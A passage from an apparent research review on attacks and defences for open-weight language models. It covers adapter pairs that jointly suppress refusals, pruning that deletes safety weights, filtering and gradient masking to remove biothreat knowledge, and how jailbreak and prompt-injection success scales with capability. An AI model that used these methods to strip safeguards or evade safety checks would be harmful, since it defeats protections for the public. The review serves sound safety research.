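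Preparing this patch took less than 20 seconds. It reduced the average success of five backdoor attacks from 77% to 39% on Llama-3-8B, from 74% to 40% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 78% to 50% on Mistral-7B. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell by about two points. Further training on clean data hardly helped. The patch weakens the backdoors but does not remove them. Huo and colleagues' two measures also leave out false refusals, which steering towards refusal can easily increase.

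### Two adapters that are harmful only as a pair

For the main experiment, Ding made two adapters, one for writing in Shakespeare's style and one for mathematics. Each improved the model at its own task, and with either one loaded alone, the model still refused harmful requests. With both loaded, it answered most of them, even though they were worded normally and contained no trigger phrase.

On Qwen2.5-7B, neither adapter alone produced any harmful answers to the test requests from AdvBench, another standard collection. With both adapters, Llama Guard 3 classified 100% of the answers as harmful, and HarmBench's classifier 91.1%. Ding made the adapters using other AdvBench requests, so HarmBench is the fairer test. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests that each model answered harmfully, according to HarmBench's classifier.

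| Model | No adapter | Style only | Mathematics only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 3.1% | 4.6% | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.5% | 10.5% | 4.0% | 68.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 5.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 60.5% |

The two adapters together had little effect on the models' other abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Qwen scored 73.4% without the adapters and 74.2% with both. Llama went from 67.8% to 67.4%.

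A toy example shows how two adapters that are safe alone can be unsafe together. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal signal is above 2, and a harmful request produces a signal of 5. An adapter that lowers the signal by 2 leaves it at 3, so the model still refuses. Adding a second adapter with the same effect lowers the signal to 1, and the model complies. Each adapter lowers the signal by the same amount, but the model stops refusing only when the signal crosses the threshold. This could happen by accident, even if neither adapter was designed to weaken refusals.

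*LoRango* (2026), a study of image models, uses a simple formula to isolate the part of an effect that comes only from combining two adapters:

interaction = (result with both) − (result with the first) − (result with the second) + (result with neither)

If the two adapters' effects just added up, the interaction would be zero. For Ding's pair on Llama3-8B, it is 60.5 − 0.9 − 1.6 + 5.6, or 63.6 percentage points. This is more than the increase over the unmodified model, because each adapter alone made Llama safer.

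Ding also combined each of the two adapters with the ordinary coding adapter. The rate was 16.4% with the style adapter added, almost the same as with the coding adapter alone, and 4.3% with the mathematics adapter added. By the same formula, these interactions are about 5 and −8 points, respectively. The dangerous effect therefore depended on the particular pair, although Ding tried only one unrelated adapter.

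Testing adapters separately can give a misleading ranking of their safety. On Llama, the ordinary coding adapter had a rate of 16.0%, while the two colluding adapters had rates of 0.9% and 1.6%, so a website that rejected the least safe uploads would have rejected the coding adapter first. When Ding spread the effect over three and four adapters, the full sets had rates of about 65%, while the individual adapters averaged 0.6% or less. But a user is less likely to load all of a larger set.

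Ding, the only author, ran all the tests offline on models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. Nobody uploaded the adapters, so the experiment doesn't show how often users would combine such a pair. An attacker could make this more likely by recommending that people use the two together.

*LoRango* provides independent support from a different kind of model, image generators. Its matched pairs of adapters produced the attacker's chosen change in 97.9% of pictures on one generator and 98.7% on another. The same adapters did so in only 2.8% to 4.6% of pictures when loaded alone, and mismatched pairs had an activation rate of 0.5% in the main test. Adding up to four unrelated adapters weakened some of the matched pairs but never brought their success rate below 87%. The effect therefore isn't limited to Ding's models, but changing a picture is a different task from suppressing refusals.

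### How many combinations there are

A website can test each upload by itself, but Ding points out that checking every combination takes far more tests. N adapters form N(N − 1)/2 pairs and N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6 triples. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that one test takes a minute on one machine.

| Adapters loaded together | Combinations of 10,000 adapters | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
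| 1 | 10,000 | 7 days |
| 2 | 49,995,000 | 95 years |
| 3 | 166,616,670,000 | 317,000 years |

A thousand machines could test all the pairs in about five weeks, which is a lot of computing but feasible. Testing all the triples would still take them more than 300 years. Sites have also grown since they held 10,000 adapters, and 200,000 adapters would form about 20 billion pairs.

Some of these combinations can't occur, because an adapter made for one base model usually doesn't fit another, whose matrices have different sizes. If 10,000 adapters were spread evenly over 20 incompatible base models, there would be about 2.5 million pairs to test instead of 50 million. But users can add adapters at different strengths, and a combination that is safe at half strength may be unsafe at full strength.

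The calculation matters to website operators who want to promise visitors that any combination is safe. It matters much less to someone who has already chosen two adapters and so has only one combination to test. Such a test would easily catch Ding's pair. With both adapters loaded, Qwen answered 68.6% of the HarmBench requests harmfully. If a user sent ten of those requests at random, the chance that all ten answers would be safe is about 1 in 100,000.

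Businesses that let software choose the adapters are in between. A service that picks up to three adapters from a library of 50 for each request could create 20,875 combinations, including single adapters. At a minute each, testing them all would take about two weeks on one machine. The service would have to repeat part of the testing whenever it added or updated an adapter.

### What each defence costs and misses

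Inspecting weights takes a website the least computation of any check, because it doesn't require running the model. Most of the work is in collecting the labelled adapters that each detector needs. But when Ding ran Sun and colleagues' classifier on the two colluding adapters for Llama, it consistently classified both as benign. Its training data included adapters with triggers but nothing that resembled a colluding pair. A new classifier trained on such pairs might do better, at least until attackers changed their method.

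Safe LoRA, a defence that Chia-Yi Hsu and colleagues published in 2024, compares a model's weights before and after safety training and treats the difference as the direction of safety. It then projects an adapter's weight changes onto that direction to score how closely the two align. This takes little work for anyone who has both versions of the model, but some developers publish only the safety-trained one.

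Ding computed these scores for a benign adapter, a harmful one and the two colluding ones. The benign adapter scored highest, the harmful one lowest and the colluding ones mostly in between, but the differences were too small to tell them apart. Ding argues that safety training also teaches a model to follow instructions coherently, so the supposed safety direction reflects both safety and coherent instruction-following. The colluding adapters had learned to give coherent, useful answers, which would have raised their scores.

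Separate scores can also mislead for a geometric reason. Suppose a check approves a correction if most of it lies along a certain axis, in either direction. Each correction can be written as a pair of numbers, with the part along the axis first and the part perpendicular to it second. The corrections (3, 2) and (−3, 2) both pass, because each has a cosine of 0.83 with the axis, ignoring the sign. Their sum is (0, 4), which has no part along the axis, so it would fail. It is unknown whether Ding's pair worked this way, but a user could avoid the problem by scoring the sum.

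Testing the model after merging is the most direct defence against a colluding pair of adapters. The user needs a few hundred harmful and harmless requests and a way to judge the answers, and needs to repeat the test whenever the set of adapters or their strengths change. They should also test the unmodified model, because judges differ so much. Llama Guard 3 classified 31.5% of the unmodified Qwen's answers to HarmBench as harmful, while the other classifier put the figure at 11.5%. Testing after merging would also have exposed the coding adapter. It would miss a hidden trigger, and attackers can spread a triggered backdoor over several adapters.

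Comparing refusal directions, as Huo and colleagues do, might be a quick additional check on a merged model. In their tests, backdoored adapters shifted the direction much more than a clean one did, and measuring the shift didn't require knowing the trigger. But they compared only one clean adapter with five backdoored ones and didn't test colluding pairs.

A digital signature would let users confirm who published an adapter and that nobody has changed it since. Signing takes almost no effort once a site supports it. It would help against the attack that Chen, Sun and colleagues describe, in which someone downloads a public adapter, adds a backdoor and republishes it as if it were the original. But a signature doesn't show that the publisher is honest or careful. The coding adapter in Ding's test would have been just as unsafe with a signature, and an attacker could publish the two adapters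 in a colluding pair under different names.

Organisations can also restrict which adapters run together. A company that approves ten adapters and allows at most two at a time has 55 cases to test, ten single adapters and 45 pairs. If it allows only one at a time, colluding adapters can't work, but users lose the flexibility that makes adapters attractive. They couldn't, for example, use a mathematics adapter and a Shakespeare adapter together. A single adapter could also still contain a trigger or accidentally weaken the model's safety.

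### Adapters that leave refusals alone

The remaining approach is to train adapters so that they don't disturb safety. Ding's two adapters are unintended evidence that this is possible. Each improved Llama at the adapter's own task and lowered Llama's rate of harmful answers, because Ding had also trained the adapter to refuse harmful requests. An honest maker could do the same. This counts against the idea that a new skill must make a model less safe, even if adapters trained without such care often have that effect.

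Training on refusals protects the model with that adapter loaded, but it doesn't guarantee anything about combinations, as the same two adapters show. A stricter condition would. Suppose x is the list of activations that a harmful request produces at the input of some layer. With two adapters loaded, the layer computes

W₀x + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x

If each adapter outputs exactly zero for this x, the layer's output is W₀x, the same as in the base model, so the next layer's input is also unchanged. If the adapters output zero at every later layer too, the model would begin its answer to that request exactly as the base model would. Adding more such adapters doesn't change this because, unlike the scores in the geometric example, their outputs always sum to zero.

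Researchers have begun to train adapters along these lines. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) presents a method called GuardSpace, which uses a sample of 520 toxic prompts to limit training to changes that should leave the model's handling of such prompts alone. According to the paper, the method preserves safety and also improves performance on the new task. *Palette* (2026) has a different purpose, which is to relax refusals in one subject for users with permission. Each adapter learns to have almost no effect outside its own subject, so that an organisation can add several together without training a new one for every combination. (Other researchers use separable modules to hold dangerous knowledge, so that a developer can leave it out.)

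In practice the effect is only close to zero, and only for requests similar to those in the training sample. Small effects can also add up. If ten adapters each lowered the refusal signal by 3% of its original strength, together they could lower it by 30%. The training also takes extra data and computation. Li and colleagues' survey of fine-tuning security found that a defence designed for one stage of an adapter's life rarely stops attacks at another.

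The largest gap is that a dishonest maker won't train an adapter this way, but users don't have to rely on the maker. They could run harmful requests through the model and measure how much each downloaded adapter changes the activations, or remove the part of the adapter's correction that acts on those activations. Measuring the change would be practical for a website with 10,000 adapters, because it would take one measurement per adapter instead of one per combination. Screening adapters this way would probably also reject many harmless ones, since an adapter that changes a model's writing style also changes how it words its refusals.

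## Whether dangerous knowledge or safety training can be confined to separable parts of a model

Methods that shield a model's refusals from a new adapter assume that safety occupies a part of the model that other training can leave alone. But if it does, someone who holds the weights may be able to find that part and delete it. For dangerous knowledge, separation helps the developer instead. If a model stores its knowledge of pathogens in one place, the developer can delete that part before release, and people who download the model never get it.

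A separable part therefore helps whoever wants to remove it. The developer of an open-weight model would like dangerous knowledge to be removable without damaging the rest of the model, and refusals to be impossible to remove without ruining it. Ordinary training seems to produce something closer to the reverse, with dangerous knowledge harder to remove cleanly and refusals easier.

### How little of a model its refusals need

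Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights that matter for refusing and for little else. They used the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and estimated the importance of each weight w as

importance = |w × ∂L/∂w|

L is the model's error in predicting a set of answers, and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which that error changes as the weight w changes. The product of w and ∂L/∂w approximates how much setting w to zero would change the error. The team computed this product once for refusals of harmful requests and once for ordinary helpful answers. They then selected the weights that scored high for refusals but not for helpful answers.

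Deleting the weights that remained, less than 3% of the total, raised the success rate of attacks on the 7-billion-parameter model from about zero to nearly 100%. The model's average score on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before.

A score of 50% is a low threshold for usefulness. Three of the six tests offer two answers and the other three usually offer four, so guessing would score about 37.5%. A model that falls from 58% to 50% has lost about 40% of its advantage over guessing, a loss of usefulness that Wei and colleagues describe as mild.

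A second method, which did less damage, searched each weight matrix for important directions instead of single weights. It removed the six directions that mattered most for safety, after excluding whatever they shared with the 96 that mattered most for usefulness. The model then failed to refuse 71% of plainly worded harmful requests, and its general score was still 58%. The team counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so some of those answers may be useless text.

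The result depended on excluding the shared weights. When the team deleted the top-scoring safety weights without checking for overlap, the general score fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. The model evidently needs many of the same weights for refusing and for other tasks.

These models are three years old, but later work on other models gives similar figures. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which switching off 0.2% to 3% of a model's neurons, its computing units, removed nearly all of its safety training. *Tripwire* (2026) cites others in which switching off less than 0.6% of the neurons in a layer was enough. It also warns that the usual ways of finding these neurons don't distinguish those specific to safety from those that matter for everything.

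### Evidence that safety and usefulness overlap

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. They compared each model's weights before and after alignment training, as Safe LoRA does, and ranked the directions of change by size. If the top directions held the model's safety, as several published defences assume, a developer could protect it by preventing later training from changing the weights in those directions.

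The team tested whether the top alignment directions were specific to safety. If they were, further training on harmful questions and answers should produce a change concentrated along those directions, and further training on mathematics problems should not. The team trained the aligned models on one or the other and kept only the part of the change that lay along the top directions. Both changes were spread in the same way.

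Changes along the top directions had larger effects than changes along random ones, on both mathematical accuracy and harmfulness. In the smallest Llama model, keeping the top quarter of the directions raised accuracy in mathematics from 13% to 21%, while keeping a random quarter raised it to 16% or 17%. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the top quarter raised the score from 2.80 to 3.29, and a random quarter raised it to between 3.05 and 3.11. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a strong effect along these top directions.

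They also tried to remove the harmful part of an update learned from training data that was 80% mathematics and 20% harmful. Removing the alignment directions made the model less harmful, but no faster than removing random directions did, and it erased more of the gain in mathematics.

Their figures for Llama-2-7B are less even. Keeping the top half of the directions raised harmfulness from 1.74 to 2.61, while keeping a random half raised it to about 2.1. Accuracy in mathematics was almost the same either way (26% and 25%). In this model, which Wei and colleagues also used, the alignment directions seem to matter more for harm than for mathematics. Even so, using these directions gave no advantage when the team tried to clean up the mixed update.

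### How much of the disagreement is method

A difference in method probably explains most of the disagreement between Wei and colleagues and Ponkshe and colleagues over whether safety can be separated from usefulness. Wei and colleagues removed only the parts of the model that support safety but not usefulness. Ponkshe and colleagues tested the directions of alignment training without excluding the part that safety shares with usefulness. When Wei and colleagues also left the shared part in, they too found that safety and usefulness fell together.

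An invented example shows how both results can be true of one model. Suppose the model computes two internal numbers, a and b, and refuses when 4a + 3b is above 5. All its other abilities depend on a alone. A harmful request sets both numbers to 1, so the total is 7 and the model refuses. Most of that total comes from a, which the other abilities also need, so safety and usefulness overlap heavily. But an attacker who sets b to 0 lowers the total to 4, and the model then complies with its other abilities intact.

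A defender can't use b in the same way. To keep later training from weakening refusals, the defender would have to protect a as well, and then the model could hardly learn anything new. The defender has to protect the whole safety mechanism, because an attacker only needs to find some part of it that nothing else depends on.

The freezing experiment by Wei and colleagues is consistent with this. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on harmless examples while freezing its most safety-relevant weights. With nothing frozen, 10 examples raised attack success to 53%, and 100 raised it to 94%. Freezing about two-thirds of all the weights reduced these figures to 23% and 89%. Fine-tuning evidently still weakened the model's safety by changing the remaining weights.

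The two teams also asked about different kinds of separation. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a direction controlling refusal can be found in a particular model, as the work on refusal directions did, but they deny that it is a stable region that belongs to safety alone and survives further training. An attacker doesn't need it to survive further training, because a downloaded copy stays the same unless the attacker changes it. Some disagreement may remain, because neither study tested whether the leftover part that Wei and colleagues deleted stays in the same place after further training, and Ponkshe and colleagues looked only at linear structure.

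Developers might be able to shrink the part of safety training that can be removed without harming a model's other abilities. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* reports that deleting the safety neurons reduced accuracy on harmless tasks substantially more in models fine-tuned with the paper's method than in the original models. This is a step towards the third view's goal of safety that nobody can remove without making the model less capable. However, the result covers only deletion, and the freezing experiment suggests that an attacker who fine-tunes the model doesn't have to delete anything.

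### Steering knowledge into one place

Developers who want to remove dangerous knowledge after training usually try "unlearning", further training that makes the model perform badly on a subject. A little more training on the subject tends to bring the knowledge back. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes controlling where in the model the knowledge is stored while the model is learning it.

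For each piece of text, training computes a gradient, a list of adjustments to the weights that would reduce the model's error. Normally any text can change any weight, so facts about viruses may end up anywhere in the model. Cloud and colleagues blocked some of the adjustments, depending on the text. In their main procedure, they added extra neurons to the model, trained it so that selected text mostly changed those neurons, and then deleted them. A short round of training on harmless text repaired the damage from the deletion.

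The first test of routing used a tiny model trained on children's stories, with stories that mentioned trees or forests standing in for dangerous material. Leaving those stories out of training worked best when all of them were labelled. When only some were labelled, routing removed more of the model's knowledge of the subject than leaving out the labelled stories did, but the model performed somewhat worse on the other stories.

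A test on a model with 0.7 billion parameters used a topic closer to a real danger. The team routed just 20 tokens connected with virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to a reserved set of neurons. Deleting these neurons harmed the model generally, raising its loss (its prediction error) by 1.69 on biology text and 1.94 on ordinary educational text. After 32 steps of repair and then 20 steps of retraining on two biology examples, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on biology text and 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

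The difference shows that the method had localised something, and it barely shrank when the team excluded the 20 tokens. But the difference is small. An increase of 0.18 means the model typically gives the correct next token about 17% less probability than before, so it has lost some of its virology knowledge but retains much of it.

### Which text changes which weights

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made the separation stricter with a method called selective gradient masking. They reserved a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject and treated three kinds of text differently.

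| Text | What training does | Weights that the text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | Discards the adjustments to all ordinary weights | Reserved only |
| Labelled as something else | Switches the reserved part off while the model reads | Ordinary only |
| Unlabelled | Nothing special | Both |

At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The training described in the middle row prepares the model for this by making it work without those weights. The earlier method did not include such training, which may be why deletion did so much damage there.

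Dangerous knowledge can leak into the other weights through unlabelled text, which may include dangerous passages that the developer's classifier missed. Cloud and colleagues had suggested that the reserved weights would learn most of this material anyway, because once they predict biology well, they also handle unlabelled biology and leave the other weights less to learn. Shilov and colleagues measured how training changed the weights and found that unlabelled examples of the unwanted subject did mainly change the reserved ones.

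They estimated the leak by training a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to be removed. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was not labeled as Spanish. After the part of the model meant to hold Spanish was deleted, the model performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, so roughly 0.7% of the unlabeled text had leaked. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data. The leak was smaller in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million parameters.

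The more realistic test removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The comparison models were trained on data from which a narrow filter had removed articles classified as biology, or a broad filter had also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given level of general ability, masking removed more knowledge of biology than either filter did. It also kept more knowledge of the neighbouring sciences than the broad filter did. Masking reduced general ability about as much as training with 5% less computation would.

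The team then tried to restore the biology knowledge through further training. A model treated with RMU, a standard unlearning method, returned to the level of an untreated model after 13 million tokens of biology. Reaching that level took 85 million tokens with the narrow filter and 92 million with either masking or the broad filter. Since biology made up 3.7% of a training set of 3.7 billion tokens, 92 million is about two-thirds of all the biology in the set. Relearning the subject therefore took an amount of text not far from the amount originally used to teach it, as one would expect if the knowledge had really gone. Masking also left the model slightly worse in general, however, which may explain some of the delay.

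### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering at a much larger scale. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% to 9% of the total. A less strict version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Running the filters took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

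The team measured the unwanted knowledge with questions from WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of facts related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. The filtered models scored about as low as they would have by guessing when they had to rate each answer without seeing the others. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where a model can sometimes work out the answer from the options. The team found no loss in abilities unrelated to biology.

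O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and the filtered models still showed substantial resistance. They report that defences added after training had resisted at most a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly disabled Circuit Breakers, a defence that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text.

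| Method and model | General ability | Unwanted knowledge | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing, 0.7 billion parameters | Loss up 0.03 after repair | Loss up 0.18 | Both figures already include 20 steps on two biology examples |
| Gradient masking, 0.25 billion | Like training with 5% less computation | Less left than with either filter below | Restored after 92 million tokens |
| Narrow filter, 0.25 billion | Slightly better on general topics, worse on related sciences | Most left of these three | Restored after 85 million tokens |
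| Broad filter, 0.25 billion | Slightly better on general topics, much worse on related sciences | Less left than with the narrow filter | Restored after 92 million tokens |
| Blocklist filters, 6.9 billion | No loss found outside biology | Near guessing on one of two tests | Still resistant after 305 million tokens |

The amounts of retraining aren't comparable across models of such different sizes, and the studies measured knowledge differently, so the last row may not be as far ahead as it looks. O'Brien and colleagues also caution that their 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and that anyone who could run it could run it for longer. They think good training text would be harder to get than computing time, and mention that WMDP's data and tests cost over $200,000 to make. A state laboratory would have the money and the experts to produce such text.

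### Facts and tendencies

Leaving examples of bad behaviour out of the training data may not make a model safer. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other teams that filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text, and some of the resulting models were easier to jailbreak after safety training than models trained on the unfiltered data. Those teams suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to resist it, which is close to West and Aydin's starting point.

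O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this holds for tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, but not for precise facts. A model can be rude without any specific knowledge, whereas details of how a virus spreads come from a small number of documents that a filter can find. If this hypothesis is right, it helps explain why the asymmetry works against developers. They can keep facts out, but refusing is a tendency, which has to be added to everything else the model has learned.

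### When the wanted and unwanted facts are the same

These experiments are easiest to interpret when the unwanted subject has a clear boundary, as Spanish does and biology does not. One sample question in WMDP-Bio is about which viral vector efficiently carries genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Gene therapy researchers need to know this, and developers can't remove it from a model only for people who would misuse it. For facts like this one, capability and vulnerability are coupled in the strict sense, as they were for the software that predicted toxicity.

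O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering did no damage when they checked general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and tested school and college biology separately. They left out MMLU's questions on virology and medical genetics because these overlapped too much with WMDP-Bio. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it removed the questions on which a doctor or virologist would be most likely to notice a loss. Shilov and colleagues add that the classifier for hazardous biology, at a setting that caught 98% of the hazardous documents, was right about only 44% of the documents it flagged. The rest were harmless by the classifier's own standard.

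More precise tools can reduce the waste. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, and reports a better trade-off that improves as models grow. The paper acknowledges that its classifier finds text related to a dangerous ability, which isn't the same as text that teaches it, and that a sufficiently large model might learn the ability from the few samples the filter misses. Cloud and colleagues expect gradient routing to improve the trade-off between wanted and unwanted knowledge, but say it can't eliminate a trade-off that is inherent in the subject.

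Another approach is to give different users access to different abilities. Gradient masking produces two models from one training run, one complete and one with the reserved part deleted. A hospital or a vaccine laboratory could use the first, and everyone else would get the second. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends this to several modules, so that one run yields several combinations of abilities. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (2026) proposes a single set of weights in which each user's privilege level determines which abilities are available.

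Access control of this kind is closer to the hard limits that Siddiqui and colleagues want than to alignment, because it doesn't depend on the model judging anyone's intentions. But it does require checking who the users are. The complete version also has to stay on a guarded server, since anyone who stole it would get the dangerous part too. For an open-weight release, only the reduced version offers any protection, and a virologist who downloads it doesn't get the knowledge that was left out.

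### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model can use a fact supplied in its prompt even if it didn't learn that fact in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract. Filtering had kept certain facts out of their training but left their ability to read and reason intact, as intended. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have the same limitation.

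How much this matters depends on where the information comes from. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if an ordinary search turns it up, the attacker could have read it without the model. The model helps more when the material is scattered or too technical for the attacker to follow, and a test with the answer in a single abstract doesn't measure this added help.

Adding Circuit Breakers to the filtered models made them fail these questions even with the abstract in the prompt. The two defences complement each other because filtering keeps the facts out of the weights and Circuit Breakers interferes when they appear in the prompt. But Circuit Breakers is added late, and further training removes such additions. Fine-tuning the models and also supplying the abstracts defeated all the defences, alone or in combination.

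The same limitation can be useful when a model runs on the developer's own server. The developer could run a filtered model for everyone and connect it to a database of sensitive research only when a trusted user is logged in. The model could use the research without storing any of it in its weights. Someone who stole the weights would still have to get into the database, and the developer could correct the database or revoke a user's access without retraining the model.

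## Whether more capable models are easier or harder to attack

Most of the experiments so far changed one part of a model and compared the result with the original. Researchers can also compare many finished models to see whether the more capable ones are easier or harder to attack. These comparisons cover models that people use, but the results are harder to interpret because the models usually differ in more than one way.

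### What a comparison across models can show

Suppose one company's models score 50 and 60 on a general exam, and attacks on them succeed 40% and 45% of the time. Another company does more safety training. Its models score 70 and 80, and attacks on them succeed 10% and 15% of the time. Within each company, the more capable model is easier to attack. Across all four models, higher scores go with lower attack success, but only because the company with the better models also did more to protect them.

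Filters can mislead in the same way. Someone who tests a commercial model through its maker's service may be testing the filters as well, while a test of an open-weight model usually covers the model alone. Many tests also use one language model to write attacks on another, and switching to a better attacker can raise the success rate even when the target hasn't changed.

Some safety tests also partly measure general ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared dozens of chat models and found that many common safety benchmarks correlate highly with capability, so a developer can present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation doesn't by itself make a benchmark good.

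### Thirty-two open models

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open-weight models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters, against 56 jailbreak techniques. The three safest were all reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, and a Qwen3-Next model with 80 billion parameters.

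Size had no consistent effect. Larger models were easier to attack in most families but harder in the Gemma family. Newer Qwen, GLM and Mistral models were generally safer than their predecessors as well as more capable. As in the invented example, comparing models within a family gives a different result from comparing generations.

The ranking doesn't show that reasoning made the top three safe, since their developers may also have put more work into safety. Ten of the models can run with or without reasoning, which allows a fairer comparison. Reasoning helped the GPT-OSS models resist jailbreaks but made several Qwen3 models easier to jailbreak.

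Part of the apparent harm from reasoning arises because Li and colleagues classed a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer contained harmful material. On one benchmark, four models averaged 16.3% unsafe responses with reasoning on and 9.3% with it off. When only final answers are counted, the figure with reasoning on falls to 10.8%. Most of the difference therefore came from harmful material in the reasoning, which many companies hide from users.

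In the same study, attackers who could interfere with a model's reasoning or answer succeeded far more often than those who could change only the prompt.

Training after the main safety training had a large effect on how easily some models could be attacked. In distillation, a developer trains one model on text that a stronger model wrote. DeepSeek used this method to pass on the reasoning style of its R1 model, and in one test the distillation raised the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-70B from 7.9% to 58.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that simple distillation generally weakens safety. But two of the distilled models became better at resisting the same type of attack, so improving a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily make it less safe. Developers can also check for weakened safety and make safety an explicit goal of the later training, as Li and colleagues recommend.

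### The gap between attacker and target

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) varied the attacker as well as the target. They had language models try to jailbreak other language models in more than 600 pairings, with 29 targets. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 forbidden requests. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam.

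More capable models were better attackers, and most were also harder targets. What mattered for a given pair was the difference between the two. Panfilov and colleagues first convert each exam score p, written as a fraction, into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and define the gap as the attacker's log-odds minus the target's. Their typical curve is then

log-odds of a successful attack = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

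If attacker and target both score 62%, the gap is zero and the formula gives a success rate of about 31%. The table shows the predicted success rate when one or both improve.

| Attacker's exam score | Target's exam score | Predicted attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 62% | 31% |
| 62% | 80% | 9% |
| 80% | 62% | 68% |
| 80% | 80% | 31% |

A more capable target is harder to attack only if its attackers don't improve too. The third row shows what could happen to a company that keeps the same chatbot for years while stronger open-weight models become available to attackers. If both sides improve equally, the prediction doesn't change.

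Panfilov and colleagues used the curve to forecast that human testers will find it harder to jailbreak models that surpass them in general ability. They assumed an exam score of 89.8% for people and treated it as a measure of how well people attack. But people learn from successful attacks and reuse them, and the study's four automated methods covered only some human tactics. Success at attacking also correlated more strongly with ability in social science than in science and engineering. This may mean that persuasion matters more than technical knowledge, though the correlation doesn't establish it.

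Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than expected from their exam scores, and Panfilov and colleagues excluded them when fitting the general trend. They suspect unusually heavy safety training was the reason. The Llama 2 models were also known for refusing harmless requests, so some of their resistance may have made them less useful. Later Llama models returned to the trend. Developers can evidently make a model more resistant than its ability would suggest, but can lose that advantage in the next version.

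The curve applies only to attackers who write prompts. To create willing attackers, the team fine-tuned 22 open-weight models on close to 1,500 harmful examples, which removed their refusals, even in models with high exam scores.

Extra computation also helps both attackers and defenders. In work cited by Panfilov and colleagues, Nikolaus Howe and others studied training models to resist attacks and concluded that attackers gain more than defenders when both use more computation. They also found that without such training, larger models tended to be slightly more robust, but not reliably.

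### Letting a model think for longer

Letting a reasoning model reason for longer before it answers can make it more capable without retraining. This avoids some of the problems of comparing different models, because the weights stay the same. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI with two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They didn't train the models against the attacks or tell them what attacks to expect.

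Some of the tasks had a clear right answer. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while an attacker added text meant to make it answer 42. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions. In many of these tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, although in some it rose first.

Longer reasoning didn't reliably help when the attacker wanted harmful advice. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to vague rules. An attacker can often find a wording for which an answer isn't clearly forbidden, and even human judges disagree about such cases. They suggest that more time may help a model apply clear rules more reliably but can't fix vague ones. They also found that an attacker can target the reasoning by trying to make the model think less.

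OpenAI's team contrasts these gains with the poor results of simply building bigger models, citing Ren and colleagues as finding that models trained with more computation were less robust to jailbreaks. Panfilov and colleagues cite the same work for nearly the opposite finding, that more capable models were harder to jailbreak with human-like attacks. The two descriptions may refer to different sets of attacks, but until someone reconciles them, the study is weak support for either trend.

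Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, allowing 100 to 16,000 tokens of reasoning. When they looked only at final answers, their results largely matched OpenAI's. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest. It also became better at keeping a secret its developer had put in the prompt. Resistance to harmful requests hardly changed.

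The results reversed when Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning. OpenAI's team had assumed that attackers can't read it, but Wu and colleagues did not. One model's reasoning was free of the attacker's content about 90% of the time at 100 tokens, but less than 20% of the time at 16,000. For harmful requests, the decline was 20 to 40 percentage points.

Their explanation is that every extra token is another chance to write something harmful. If each token carries a risk of at least p, the chance that a text of L tokens contains something harmful is at least

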